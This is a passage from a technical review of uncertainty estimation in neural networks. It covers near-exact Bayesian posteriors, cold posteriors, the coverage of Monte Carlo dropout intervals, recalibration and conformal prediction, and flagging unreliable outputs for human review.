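- With far more examples than hidden units, the two agree again, but simulations suggest that many learning problems would need an unreasonable amount of data to get there.

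In the intermediate case, where the number of hidden units equals the number of examples, the stated uncertainty becomes far too small as the penalty shrinks to zero. The formula for the error tends to infinity, while the formula for the posterior variance stays finite.

An analyst who wants less conservative balls has to use a weaker penalty than the one that gives the most accurate predictions. Baek and colleagues estimate the noise level from the training error, which falls under a weaker penalty because the network fits the training data more closely. The lower noise estimate shrinks the balls, even though a weaker penalty normally means a vaguer prior and more uncertainty.

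They do not prove coverage itself, which would also require knowing how much the two quantities fluctuate. Their simulations suggest that the fluctuations resemble those in a much simpler model that David Freedman studied in 1999. In *Theory and Practice of Bayesian Methods in Inverse Problems*, Baek (2024) describes that model as a vastly simplified inverse problem and calls the similarities surprising. He does not try to connect his results on inverse problems with those on networks.

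### Near-exact posteriors for real networks

No formula gives the posterior of a realistic network, but a long enough computation can approximate it closely. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 specialised processors. They drew 720 samples for a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. Because this nearly eliminates the approximation error, any remaining fault must come mostly from the prior or the likelihood.

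The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, both on the original test photographs and on versions corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. SGLD is a sampler that uses only part of the data at each step. Agreement is the share of photographs for which a method chooses the same class as HMC.

| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, original | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
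|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |

The agreement figures in the HMC row compare one HMC run with two others, so they show how far even HMC is from exact. The runs' predictions had converged well, though some individual weights still differed between runs.

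On the original photographs, the near-exact posterior was the most accurate method, and it was conservative, with confidence lower than its accuracy. An oversmoothing prior would instead produce overconfidence, although the calibration of class probabilities is not the same as the coverage of an unknown function.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of weight prior did not matter much. They tried a wide range of variances for a Gaussian prior, and every setting gave better results than ordinary training. On a task of classifying film reviews, Gaussian, logistic and mixture priors all had accuracies between 86% and 87%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide weight prior favours networks that are each very confident, but that these networks disagree, so their average need not be overconfident. They also conclude that the architecture influences which functions are plausible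 more than the weight prior does. The variance of a weight prior is at best a loose counterpart to the exponent $\alpha$, which sets the smoothness directly in an inverse problem.

### Why exact inference fails on corrupted images

On corrupted photographs, HMC went from the most accurate method to the least accurate. Under coarse pixelation, one of the worst cases, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to directions in which the training data never vary.

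Pictures of handwritten digits have corner pixels that are always black. The network multiplies each of these pixels by a weight, but a black pixel has the value zero, so the weight doesn't affect the training outputs and the data don't constrain it. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, as it is for a coefficient with $\kappa_i = 0$ in an inverse problem. Ordinary training with weight decay instead sets the weight to zero. If noise later makes a corner pixel nonzero, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but each posterior sample multiplies the pixel by a random weight drawn from the prior. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs, and extend it to the small patches that convolutional networks process.

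These random contributions would average out in a linear model without changing the mean prediction, but they do not average out after a rectified linear unit, which passes on only positive signals. If the pixel has value $c$ and its weight has prior standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the unit's average output from that pixel alone is $c\sigma_w/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,c\sigma_w$. A mismatch that would only widen a linear model's intervals can therefore shift a neural network's mean prediction.

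The experiments support this explanation. When the researchers added noise to digits along directions in which the training data hardly vary, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell sharply but the ordinary network's did not. Very small training sets also leave many directions undetermined. After training on 50 digits, the Bayesian network was 53% accurate and the ordinary network 66%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

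Changing the prior helped, which is good evidence that the prior was at fault. When Izmailov and colleagues gave the first-layer weights a small prior variance in directions where the training inputs vary little, a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits rose from 33% to 58%. Images corrupted by fog or changes in brightness needed a different prior.

This remedy reverses the usual advice for inverse problems, where a prior that allows too little variation is more dangerous than one that allows too much. In the two-feature example, setting each weight's prior variance to its feature's variance would give the second weight a prior standard deviation of 0.01, so its true value of 3 would lie 300 prior standard deviations from zero. Such a prior protects a network if the new variation is meaningless noise but makes it badly overconfident if the variation matters, and there is no way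 to tell from the training data which is the case.

### Do networks need colder posteriors?

The conservatism of network posteriors has its own long-running dispute. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), by Wenzel and colleagues, reports that careful sampling from the posterior gave worse predictions than ordinary training. Predictions improved when the researchers sharpened the posterior into

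$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto p(w \mid D)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

They call this a cold posterior, and ask what use more accurate approximations would be if the exact posterior is poor.

Cooling a normal posterior multiplies its variance by $T$, so $T = 0.01$ makes every interval ten times narrower. If the original 95% interval had exactly 95% coverage, the cooled one would have 16%. A cold posterior can be justified as a statement of uncertainty only if the original was much too wide.

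In their HMC experiments, Izmailov and colleagues found little need for cooling. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. They also reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues, and the benefit of cooling disappeared once they turned off data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of each picture. Augmentation arguably supplies more information than the likelihood accounts for, which would leave the posterior too wide.

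*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of the three factors in its title, so augmentation is not the only cause. Curation means that the data set's builders kept only pictures with clear labels, so the labels contain less noise than the likelihood assumes. As before, overstating the noise makes the posterior too wide. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect, and that priors chosen with the help of data seem to weaken it in small models but strengthen it in large ones. Baek and colleagues offer another possible explanation, since the posterior in their random-features model was too wide when the network was large and the noise was low.

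Much of this dispute is therefore about the likelihood. The smoothness theorems assume the likelihood is correct, so we cannot use them to tell whether a network's posterior is too wide or too narrow.

### When the training set is the prior

Researchers also train networks to solve inverse problems. They simulate many unknowns, compute noisy measurements of each, and train a network to recover the unknown from its measurements. The inverse-problem results apply directly to these networks because the simulated unknowns are draws from a prior, even if researchers don't describe them that way.

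In the one-number example with $\kappa = 0.1$, $n = 100$ and prior variance 0.25, a network might train on millions of simulated pairs $(\mu, Y)$, with each $\mu$ drawn from that prior. The function of $Y$ with the smallest average squared error is the posterior mean, which here is $2Y$. If the network also learns the variance of its errors, it gets the posterior variance, 0.2, so its 95% intervals have half-width 0.88. The average coverage of these intervals depends on the population the network is then used on.

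| Standard deviation of the true values in use | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.8% |
| 0.5, as in training | 95% |
| 1.5 | 53% |

More simulations from the same distribution would not change the table, because the network has already learned the posterior exactly. In this setting, a distribution shift in the unknowns is the same as a wrong prior.

Some networks produce samples from the whole posterior. *Conditional Flow Matching for Bayesian Posterior Inference* (2025) trains a network to turn random draws into posterior samples for any given measurement. It proves that the network's credible sets converge to those of the exact posterior if certain smoothness conditions hold and the unknowns lie in a bounded range. A converged network has all the coverage properties of the exact posterior, including the bad ones. A network with limited training may have further errors.

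This example also involves two posteriors that are easy to confuse. The posterior for $\mu$ given one measurement has standard deviation 0.45, however long the training lasts. The posterior for the network's weights given the simulations describes uncertainty about the function $2Y$, which disappears with unlimited simulations. Dropout is meant to approximate the second posterior, but the inverse-problem theorems are about the first. An engineer who reports only the dropout spread of a reconstruction network therefore leaves out the uncertainty due to the measurement, which has to come from the noise term $1/\tau$. That term is the same for every input.

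### The dilemma for dropout

Premise 2 is therefore a theorem for networks with fixed features and for networks that learn an inverse problem's posterior from simulations. For networks in which every layer learns, it is an analogy. As in inverse problems, the prior determines whatever the data do not, but no theorem here links the variance of a weight prior to coverage of the whole function. On the photographs, HMC was conservative, contrary to the more specific expectation that default priors would make exact posteriors overconfident.

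Premise 3 then has a problem whether or not dropout is close to the exact posterior. If it is close, it has whatever faults that posterior has. If it is not, the coverage theorems cannot show that its intervals are bad, but users can no longer cite Bayesian theory in their defense.

The evidence from corrupted images favours the second possibility. Izmailov and colleagues list dropout among the approximate methods that cope well with such images. They argue that a network trained with dropout is close to a single best-fitting network, in which the weights on unused inputs are near zero. Removing some of its units does not make the remaining ones sensitive to those inputs. They did not test this argument on dropout directly, but they did test mean-field variational inference. Its accuracy on noisy digits was 63%, compared with 43% for HMC and 71% for ordinary training. It was more robust than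 HMC because it could not reproduce the posterior in the directions that reduce accuracy on noisy images.

The same property limits which unusual inputs dropout can detect. If weight decay has set a corner pixel's weight to zero, dropping that connection doesn't change the output, so brightening the pixel doesn't widen the spread of predictions. An exact posterior does become more uncertain when the pixel is bright, but its predictions are worse. Dropout's behaviour is preferable when the bright pixel is dust on the lens. On a medical scan, however, it could be a lesion in a region that was blank in every training image, and the missing uncertainty would then be a serious fault.

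There are cases between the two sides of the dilemma. An approximation can differ greatly from the posterior over the weights and still give similar intervals for the predictions that matter, as the inducing-variable methods did for a function's value at one point. A Bayesian derivation is also a poor guide to how closely a method approximates the posterior. In the HMC comparison, deep ensembles, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, agreed with the near-exact posterior more often than mean-field variational inference did. The comparison did not include dropout, so its distance from the posterior of a large image classifier remains unknown.

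Dropout can still be worth using without its Bayesian justification. Gal's student Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, points out that the classic arguments for Bayesian reasoning apply only to exact inference. Under those arguments, every approximation is irrational, and there is no way to choose between them. He proposes judging an approximation by the quality of the decisions based on it, measured on held-out data. A method can pass that test without resembling any posterior, but it must be tested again for each new kind of data or decision, because good results in one setting don't guarantee good results in another that looks similar.

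## Measured coverage of dropout intervals, before and after recalibration

No theorem guarantees the coverage of dropout intervals, but anyone with enough test cases with known answers can measure it. Measured coverage depends mostly on whether the intervals were first recalibrated on similar cases. Without recalibration, coverage has been poor in recent tests. With it, coverage is often close to nominal, for reasons that have little to do with Bayesian inference.

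### Dropout without adjustment

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested dropout on synthetic curves, so they knew the true values. Each curve was a sine wave plus a random quadratic. They compared a dropout network, which had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 15%, with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They fitted each method to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with none in the middle stretch between −0.5 and 0.5, and drew its 95% band.

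The Gaussian process and the sampled network had narrow uncertainty bands near the data and much wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. Dropout's band had almost the same width everywhere, even when noisier data widened it. The same thing happened in two dimensions, where the network trained on 10,000 points surrounding a circular hole in the data. Its predictions inside the hole were far off, but their spread was no larger than outside. These results agree with Foong and colleagues, who showed that two hidden layers are enough in principle to express uncertainty in a gap, but that training does not produce it.

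Djupskås and colleagues then retrained the dropout network from different random starting weights. Each new network had a band of nearly constant width, but their predictions differed most where there were no data, so pooling them gave a band that widened in the gap, much like the Bayesian ones. The pooled band resembled the Bayesian ones even more closely when the researchers left out dropout. The useful part of the pooled spread came from the random starts, and getting it requires training several networks, which dropout is meant to avoid.

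These are toy problems with one or two inputs, and the comparison is imperfect. The dropout network used a different kind of hidden unit from the sampled network and applied dropout only to the hidden layers, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires it before every layer of weights. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. They also judged the bands by shape and did not measure coverage. A band of constant width could well contain the truth more than 95% of the time near the data and far less often in the gap.

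Vavrek, MacDonald and Lai (2026) measured coverage in *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup*. When many photons reach a radiation detector at almost the same instant, it records one combined pattern of energy instead of separate events. They trained a network on 120,000 simulated patterns to estimate what fraction of the energy came from the photons of interest. The network had one dropout layer with a rate of 50%, and they ran each new pattern through the network 200 times.

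The dropout standard deviation averaged 0.035, while the network's typical error was 0.145. At every nominal level, the intervals contained the true fraction less often than stated. The difference between nominal level and coverage averaged 33 percentage points over all levels from 0 to 100%, and would be 50 if no interval contained the true fraction. Patterns with more spread also had larger errors, so the spread did carry some information.

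The intervals are narrow partly because the spread from dropout does not include the uncertainty due to the measurement. This omission matters here because two different mixtures of photons can produce almost the same pattern.

### Adding a learned noise level

Astronomers have used dropout intervals that include measurement uncertainty since 2017, when Perreault Levasseur, Hezaveh and Wechsler published *Uncertainties in Parameters Estimated with Neural Networks*. They studied gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. Their network used a simulated image of each lens to estimate the eight numbers that describe the lens.

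Instead of the fixed noise term $1/\tau$, the network has a second output for each quantity, a noise variance $\sigma^2$ that can differ from image to image. Training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\log\sigma^2,$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\hat y$ the prediction. A large $\sigma^2$ reduces the first term and increases the second, and the best compromise is the average squared error on images of that kind. Nobody has to tell the network what the noise is. To get an interval, the researchers ran each image through the network 2,000 times with dropout on, added a random normal error of variance $\sigma^2$ to each output, and took the range that held the required share of the results.

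Networks were trained with dropout rates of 20%, 10%, 3% and 1%. The two highest rates gave conservative intervals, while 1% gave slightly overconfident ones. The 3% rate was chosen, and it gave the following coverage on 1,000 simulated images. Where a row has two figures, they are for the horizontal and vertical components.

| Quantity | Nominal 68.3% | Nominal 95.5% | Nominal 99.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
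| Radius of the ring | 74.8% | 95.5% | 99.3% |
| Ellipticity of the lens | 62.3%, 62.2% | 93.8%, 93.6% | 99.1%, 99.0% |
| Position of the lens | 73.3%, 71.9% | 97.0%, 97.5% | 99.3%, 99.4% |
| Distortion by outside mass | 62.0%, 62.5% | 93.3%, 93.5% | 99.2%, 98.6% |
| Magnification | 66.5% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Average of all eight | 66.9% | 94.8% | 99.2% |

The researchers seem to have picked the dropout rate using the same 1,000 images. They had only four rates to choose from, so this can have improved the averages only a little. The averages hide some real errors, because the conservative intervals for position and radius offset the overconfident ones for ellipticity and distortion. Several rows are off by around six percentage points, which is too much to be luck, since chance would move a coverage of 68% by about 1.5 points in a sample of this size.

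A simplified calculation suggests why high dropout rates make the intervals too wide. Let $A$ be the average squared error of the network's mean prediction on the training images, and let $v$ be the variance due to dropout. Dropout is on during training, so training fits the noise output to an average squared error of $A + v$. At test time the random runs add $v$ a second time, so the total variance is $A + 2v$.

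If the network did as well on new images as on the training images, its intervals would be too wide at any dropout rate above zero. It usually does worse on new images because it has overfitted. If its average squared error on new images is $A + g$, the width is right when $2v = g$. On this account, the rate that gives good coverage is the one whose spread makes up for the overfitting, regardless of the spread of a posterior over the weights, so a network that hardly overfits would need very little dropout.

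### Choosing the rate by coverage

Later studies of gravitational lenses used the same procedure but chose different dropout rates. Morningstar, Hezaveh and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Interferometric Observations of Strong Gravitational Lenses*, worked with images from arrays of radio telescopes. They tried rates from 0 to 50% on a validation set, chose 1%, and tested the network on about 1,400 other simulated images. They report that coverage matched the nominal levels but give no figures. Pearson, Maresca and colleagues (2021), in *Strong lens modelling*, simulated images from the Euclid space telescope and chose 5%. They report coverage for the same 10,000 images they used to tune the rate.

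The most thorough and most recent test comes from Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026). In *Complete Multi-Band Structural Characterization for 10 Million Galaxies in the Hyper Suprime-Cam*, they used neural networks to estimate the brightness and radius of each galaxy in a large sky survey, and the share of its light that comes from the central bulge. They divided the survey by distance and colour filter and trained a separate network for each combination that an earlier catalogue had not covered. For each network they tried dropout rates between 0.001% and 0.1% and picked the one with the best coverage on a validation set. They then measured coverage on a total of about 11,000 galaxies that they had not used for training or tuning. The table shows coverage averaged over the three properties.

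| Galaxies and filter | Rate chosen | Nominal 68.3% | Nominal 95.5% | Nominal 99.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, red | 0.006% | 72.1% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| Near, near-infrared | 0.010% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Middle, green | 0.020% | 72.4% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Middle, near-infrared | 0.008% | 74.3% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| Far, green | 0.020% | 74.6% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Far, red | 0.040% | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |

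In every row, coverage at the middle level is within about 1.5 percentage points of nominal, but the 68% intervals are too wide and the 99.7% intervals are too narrow. True values fall outside the 99.7% intervals between three and seven times as often as they should. No dropout rate can correct both problems, because the actual errors include more extreme values than the stated distribution allows, and widening that distribution to cover them would make the 68% intervals even more conservative.

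Nobody knows the true structure of a distant galaxy, so Sarkar and colleagues compared the network with GALFIT, a conventional program that fits a bulge and a disc to each image. Their coverage figures in the table therefore measure how often the intervals contain GALFIT's estimates, and can't reveal a bias that GALFIT and the network share. The lens studies avoid this problem by using simulated images, where the true values are known, but the simulations have to resemble real images.

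### What a tuned rate means

The chosen dropout rates range from 5% down to 0.006%, a difference of more than 800-fold. By Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for a single layer, this changes the dropout spread by a factor of about 30. At a rate of 0.006%, a layer of 1,000 units keeps every unit in 94% of runs, so the network hardly changes from run to run. Most of the interval's width then probably comes from the learned noise level, although Sarkar and colleagues found that even lower rates made their intervals too narrow.

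The range alone does not refute a Bayesian reading, because the networks differ in size, task and training data, and their posteriors would differ too. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues offer a Bayesian reading in which the dropout rate sets the strength of a prior on the weights, so tuning the rate amounts to selecting an appropriate prior. Statisticians do use data to choose a prior, as in the empirical Bayes method that Szabó and colleagues studied.

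Empirical Bayes fits the prior to the data, and the width of the posterior follows from that fit. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues instead start from the coverage they want and adjust the dropout rate until they get it. That would work for any setting that controls the width of the intervals, whether or not it had a Bayesian meaning. They even suggest splitting the last layers of the network into branches, one for each quantity, and giving each branch the rate that calibrates it best.

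Good coverage after such tuning is therefore weak evidence that dropout approximates a posterior, but good evidence that the intervals work on similar images, which is what an astronomer needs to know. The tuning also makes the argument from wrong priors much weaker, because intervals fitted to held-out cases no longer depend on a correct posterior.

### Multiplying the spread by a constant

Tuning the rate means training a new network for every rate. A cheaper method, variance scaling, trains one network and multiplies all its standard deviations by the same factor $s$. Suppose an analyst has $n$ held-out cases with errors $e_i$ and stated standard deviations $\sigma_i$. If the real errors are normal with standard deviation $s\sigma_i$, their log-likelihood is

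$$-n\log s - \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \text{constant},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$s^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the errors are on average as large as the network's uncertainty estimates, $s$ is 1. The factor does not change the predictions or the ranking of cases by certainty.

For the photon detector, Vavrek and colleagues chose a single scaling factor, 5.7, to match the average spread to the size of the observed errors. If the errors were normal and 5.7 times as large as stated, a nominal 95% interval would have only about 27% coverage before rescaling. They fitted the factor on half of the validation set and checked it on the other half, though the check is not completely independent because they had already used the whole set to decide when to stop training. Rescaling reduced the average difference between nominal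 level and coverage from 33 percentage points to 15.

Much of the remaining error comes from the shape of the distribution, which no constant can change. Vavrek and colleagues also tried isotonic recalibration, which relabels the intervals instead of stretching them. For example, if the nominal 90% intervals contain the truth in half of the held-out cases, the method reports them as 50% intervals. It relabels all levels at once by fitting a curve that never decreases. The average difference fell to 5 points, and coverage was almost exactly right up to a nominal level of about 50%.

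Relabelling works poorly at high levels when the original spread is far too small. If the standard deviation is 5.7 times too small, a correct 95% interval must extend 11 stated standard deviations to each side. Its original label would be so close to 100% that ordinary computer arithmetic would round it to 100%. This may be why the correction worked less well in the upper half of the range.

### Split conformal prediction

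Variance scaling gives the right coverage only if the errors have the assumed shape. Split conformal prediction, the correction that the imaging studies applied to Bayesian regions, needs no such assumption. With dropout it works like this:

1. Train the network and set aside 199 cases that played no part in the training.
2. For each of them, divide the size of the error by the stated standard deviation. The result, $|y_i - \hat y_i|/\sigma_i$, is the case's score.
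3. Sort the scores and take the 190th smallest. Call it $q$.
4. For a new input with prediction $\hat y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, report the interval $\hat y \pm q\sigma$.

The number 190 is 95% of 200, the 199 held-out cases plus the new one. For $n$ held-out cases, the rule is to multiply $n + 1$ by 0.95 and round up. With fewer than 19 held-out cases, the result exceeds $n$, and no finite interval can guarantee 95% coverage.

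The interval is guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 95%. If the new case's true value were already known, it would have a score too, making 200 scores in total. If the 200 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new score is no larger than $q$, which happens exactly when its rank is 190 or lower. The probability of this is $190/200 = 0.95$, and ties between scores can only raise it.

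This proof doesn't use a prior, a likelihood or a posterior. The coverage will still be 95% even if the network is badly wrong and its spread is meaningless. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, so the main requirement is that the held-out cases and the new ones come from the same population.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out cases, so the coverage from any one set may be higher or lower. With 199 scores, it has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points and will usually lie between 92% and 98%. More held-out cases reduce this variation.

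This guarantee also averages over new inputs, just as the guarantee for an exact posterior averages over truths drawn from the prior. Here, though, the average is over the population the cases come from, rather than one the analyst has assumed. Neither guarantee covers each input separately. If one patient in ten is a child, a hospital could get 95% coverage overall from intervals that contain the truth for 97% of its adult patients and 77% of the children. An analyst who can name such a group in advance can calibrate it separately, because the same proof applies within the group. Separate calibration does not help with hard cases that nobody has recognised as hard.

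### The length of calibrated intervals

Conformal prediction gives every method 95% coverage, so we can compare methods by the length of their intervals rather than by coverage. Suppose half of all inputs are easy, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with normal errors of standard deviation 3. Three methods make the same predictions but use different spreads, and we calculate the factor $q$ from a very large set of held-out cases.

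| Stated spread, easy / hard | $q$ | Half-width, easy / hard | Average half-width | Coverage, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 1.96 | 1.96 / 5.88 | 3.92 | 95% / 95% |
| 1 / 1 | 4.93 | 4.93 / 4.93 | 4.93 | 100% / 90% |
| 3 / 1 | 4.93 | 14.80 / 4.93 | 9.87 | 100% / 90% |

All three methods have 95% coverage overall. A method that cannot distinguish easy inputs from hard ones needs intervals a quarter longer on average than a method that can, and it still misses the truth twice as often on the hard inputs. A method that gives hard inputs the smaller spread needs intervals two and a half times as long. Multiplying all of a method's stated spreads by the same factor does not change these intervals. If the first method's stated spreads had been 0.1 and 0.3, $q$ would have been 19.6 and the intervals the same.

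The photon study shows that dropout's spread may be of little use even after its size is corrected. After rescaling, the average standard deviation was about 0.20, which Vavrek and colleagues call wide for a fraction between 0 and 1. The network's overall error was 0.145. An analyst who ignored dropout and used 0.145 as the uncertainty for every pattern would have reported less uncertainty on average. This comparison is rough because the rescaled intervals were still not calibrated at every level. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that applying dropout in every layer might give narrower calibrated intervals, but they have not tried it.

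Calibrated dropout intervals can also be longer than those of a slower method. On real radio images of five lenses, Morningstar and colleagues compared their network with conventional modelling, which searches for the lens that best reproduces the measurements. The estimates were consistent, and the network's uncertainties were typically larger, but by less than a factor of two. The network took about a second per lens on one graphics processor, while sampling the conventional posterior took more than a month on about 1,000 processor cores. The longer intervals may be justified. Morningstar and colleagues argue that conventional models can be biased by their own assumptions, and that the network's intervals include such errors because the researchers calibrated them on cases with known answers.

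### New data that differ from the calibration data

All these corrections rely on held-out cases that resemble the new ones. Under a distribution shift, the conformal guarantee no longer applies, and coverage depends on whether the stated spread grows with the errors. If both double, the scores and the coverage stay the same. If the errors double but the spread does not change, the coverage of a 95% interval with normal errors falls to 67%. If the errors triple, it falls to 49%. Recalibration multiplies the spread by a factor fixed beforehand, so it cannot correct for a spread that fails to grow with the errors.

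Whether dropout's spread responds to a change seems to depend on what has changed. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues tested their lens network on images with more noise than any in its training set, and the stated uncertainties kept growing. They do not report coverage for the noisiest images. Within the range of the training data, their intervals for the ring's radius had similar coverage on very clear images (96.8% at a nominal 95.5%) and on images with ten times as much noise (95.9%). The learned noise output was probably responsible for much of this, since it is designed to estimate the noise in an image.

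Dropout uncertainties were less reliable on images with unfamiliar structure. Pearson and colleagues trained their network on smooth, idealised lenses and chose the 5% dropout rate on similar images, then tested the network on increasingly realistic sets of 1,000 images. On simple lenses, the stated uncertainties matched the errors. When the researchers added other galaxies in front of the lens and behind it, the uncertainties were still about right for the great majority of images, but noticeably more images had uncertainties that were far too small. For lenses taken from a detailed simulation of galaxy formation, the uncertainties were too small for all three estimated quantities, and those for the ring's radius were so small that they barely showed on the plots.

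Pearson and colleagues do not report coverage for these sets, but the errors allow a rough estimate. The typical error in the radius was 0.009 arcseconds for the simplest lenses and 0.035 for the simulated galaxies. If the intervals had kept the same width, coverage at a nominal 95% would have dropped to about 39%. Part of the increase in error has other causes. The simulated galaxies have irregular shapes, so even their "true" values come from fitting a simple profile, and many produce smaller rings with less detail.

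In one of their methods, the researchers pass the network's estimates and uncertainties to a conventional modelling program as a starting point. They expected the uncertainties to be too small for complex lenses, so they doubled them all, and the results got worse overall. A wider starting range makes the program's search harder, so this was not a direct test of coverage. It does show that widening every interval does harm when most were already the right size.

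The curves with a gap in their data support the same conclusion. An analyst recalibrating Djupskås and colleagues' dropout band would have to use held-out points from the regions that have data, so the scaling factor would suit those regions. The band has constant width, and multiplying it by a constant would leave it just as uninformative in the gap.

A shift can arise even between a survey and its own calibration set. Most galaxies in the catalogue are faint, but Sarkar and colleagues chose their training, validation and test sets to represent bright and faint galaxies about equally, because a network learns rare types better that way. They also discarded the galaxies that GALFIT had fitted poorly, which made up between 31% and 51% of each sample and may include many merging and irregular ones. The coverage in their table is therefore an average over a brighter, better-fitted population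 than the full catalogue. They acknowledge that it applies most directly to galaxies that a bulge and a disc describe reasonably well.

To guard against inputs that the networks could not handle, Sarkar and colleagues removed galaxies whose predicted radius or brightness lay well outside the range of the training data, which excluded between 0.2% and 5.9% of each sample. They also left all the far galaxies seen through the green filter out of the public catalogue. Average coverage for that group was close to that of the others, but the nominal 68.3% intervals for brightness contained GALFIT's value 86.9% of the time. At that distance the green filter records light that left the galaxy as ultraviolet, which shows clumps of young stars better than the bulge and disc. The network gave wider intervals for these galaxies, but Sarkar and colleagues considered the estimates themselves too unreliable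 to release.

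## What flagging unreliable outputs requires

If a hospital uses dropout to choose which scans a radiologist rechecks, wrong outputs need to have larger spreads than right ones, but the 95% intervals do not need to contain the truth 95% of the time. Premise 4, that poor coverage matters for flagging, therefore holds for only some ways of setting the flag.

### Answering some cases and referring the rest

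In this use, which researchers call selective prediction, the model answers the cases it is most certain about and passes the rest to a person. Researchers call the share of cases answered "coverage", but that word also refers to how often an interval contains the truth, so "share answered" is a clearer name. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses "coverage" to mean the share answered, and defines selective risk as the average error among the answered cases.

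The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases against the share answered. To draw it, one sorts the cases from most to least certain and computes the error rate for the most certain 1%, then 2%, and so on up to 100%. If the uncertainty is unrelated to the errors, the curve is flat. A perfect ordering puts every error last. In an example from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), a classifier is wrong on 29% of cases, so with a perfect ordering it could answer 71% without a mistake. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all shares answered, and lower is better. A more accurate classifier has a smaller area even if its ordering is poor, so the 2018 paper subtracts the area that a perfect ordering would give.

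Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Medical papers also use AUROC to measure how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, and a model can do that well even if its uncertainty doesn't separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

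### Order and scale

Suppose 1,000 outputs have reported spreads that run evenly from 0 to 2. A clinic with time to recheck 100 of them picks those with the largest spreads, all above 1.8. If every spread is halved, the cutoff falls to 0.9 and the clinic rechecks the same 100 cases. But for a clinic that rechecks every output with a spread above 1, the halving reduces the number of cases from 500 to none.

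Flagging by rank only requires uncertainty estimates that put the outputs in the right order. Intervals that are far too narrow can still produce good flags, and correcting their width does not improve the flags if the order stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that after any recalibration that preserves the order, the model still answers the same cases, including the ones it gets wrong.

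Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking of outputs either. A classifier that is right 90% of the time could report 90% confidence in every answer. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that its measured calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the mistakes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) describe a milder version of the problem. The usual calibration error compares average confidence with average accuracy within groups of similarly confident outputs, so a group can score well even when the reported confidence is as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones.

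Some recalibration methods do change the order. Histogram binning gives every output within a range the same confidence, so the choice of which of them to flag becomes random. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This preserves the order when there are two classes, but may not when there are three. Suppose a network gives one image probabilities of 69% and 31% for two classes, and another image 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% for three. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 60% and 55%, which reverses the order of the images. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the quality of the ordering largely unchanged.

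Scale also matters when a user combines outputs from several models. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) tests five versions of a classifier, each with its own temperature. The area under the curve for the pooled outputs can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate areas, because a given confidence does not mean the same thing in every version. A hospital that updates its network but keeps the old threshold has a similar problem. Coverage matters most when the threshold has a physical meaning, because a rule such as "recheck any tumour whose measured width could be wrong by more than 5 mm" needs intervals of the right size.

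### When the spread ignores the error

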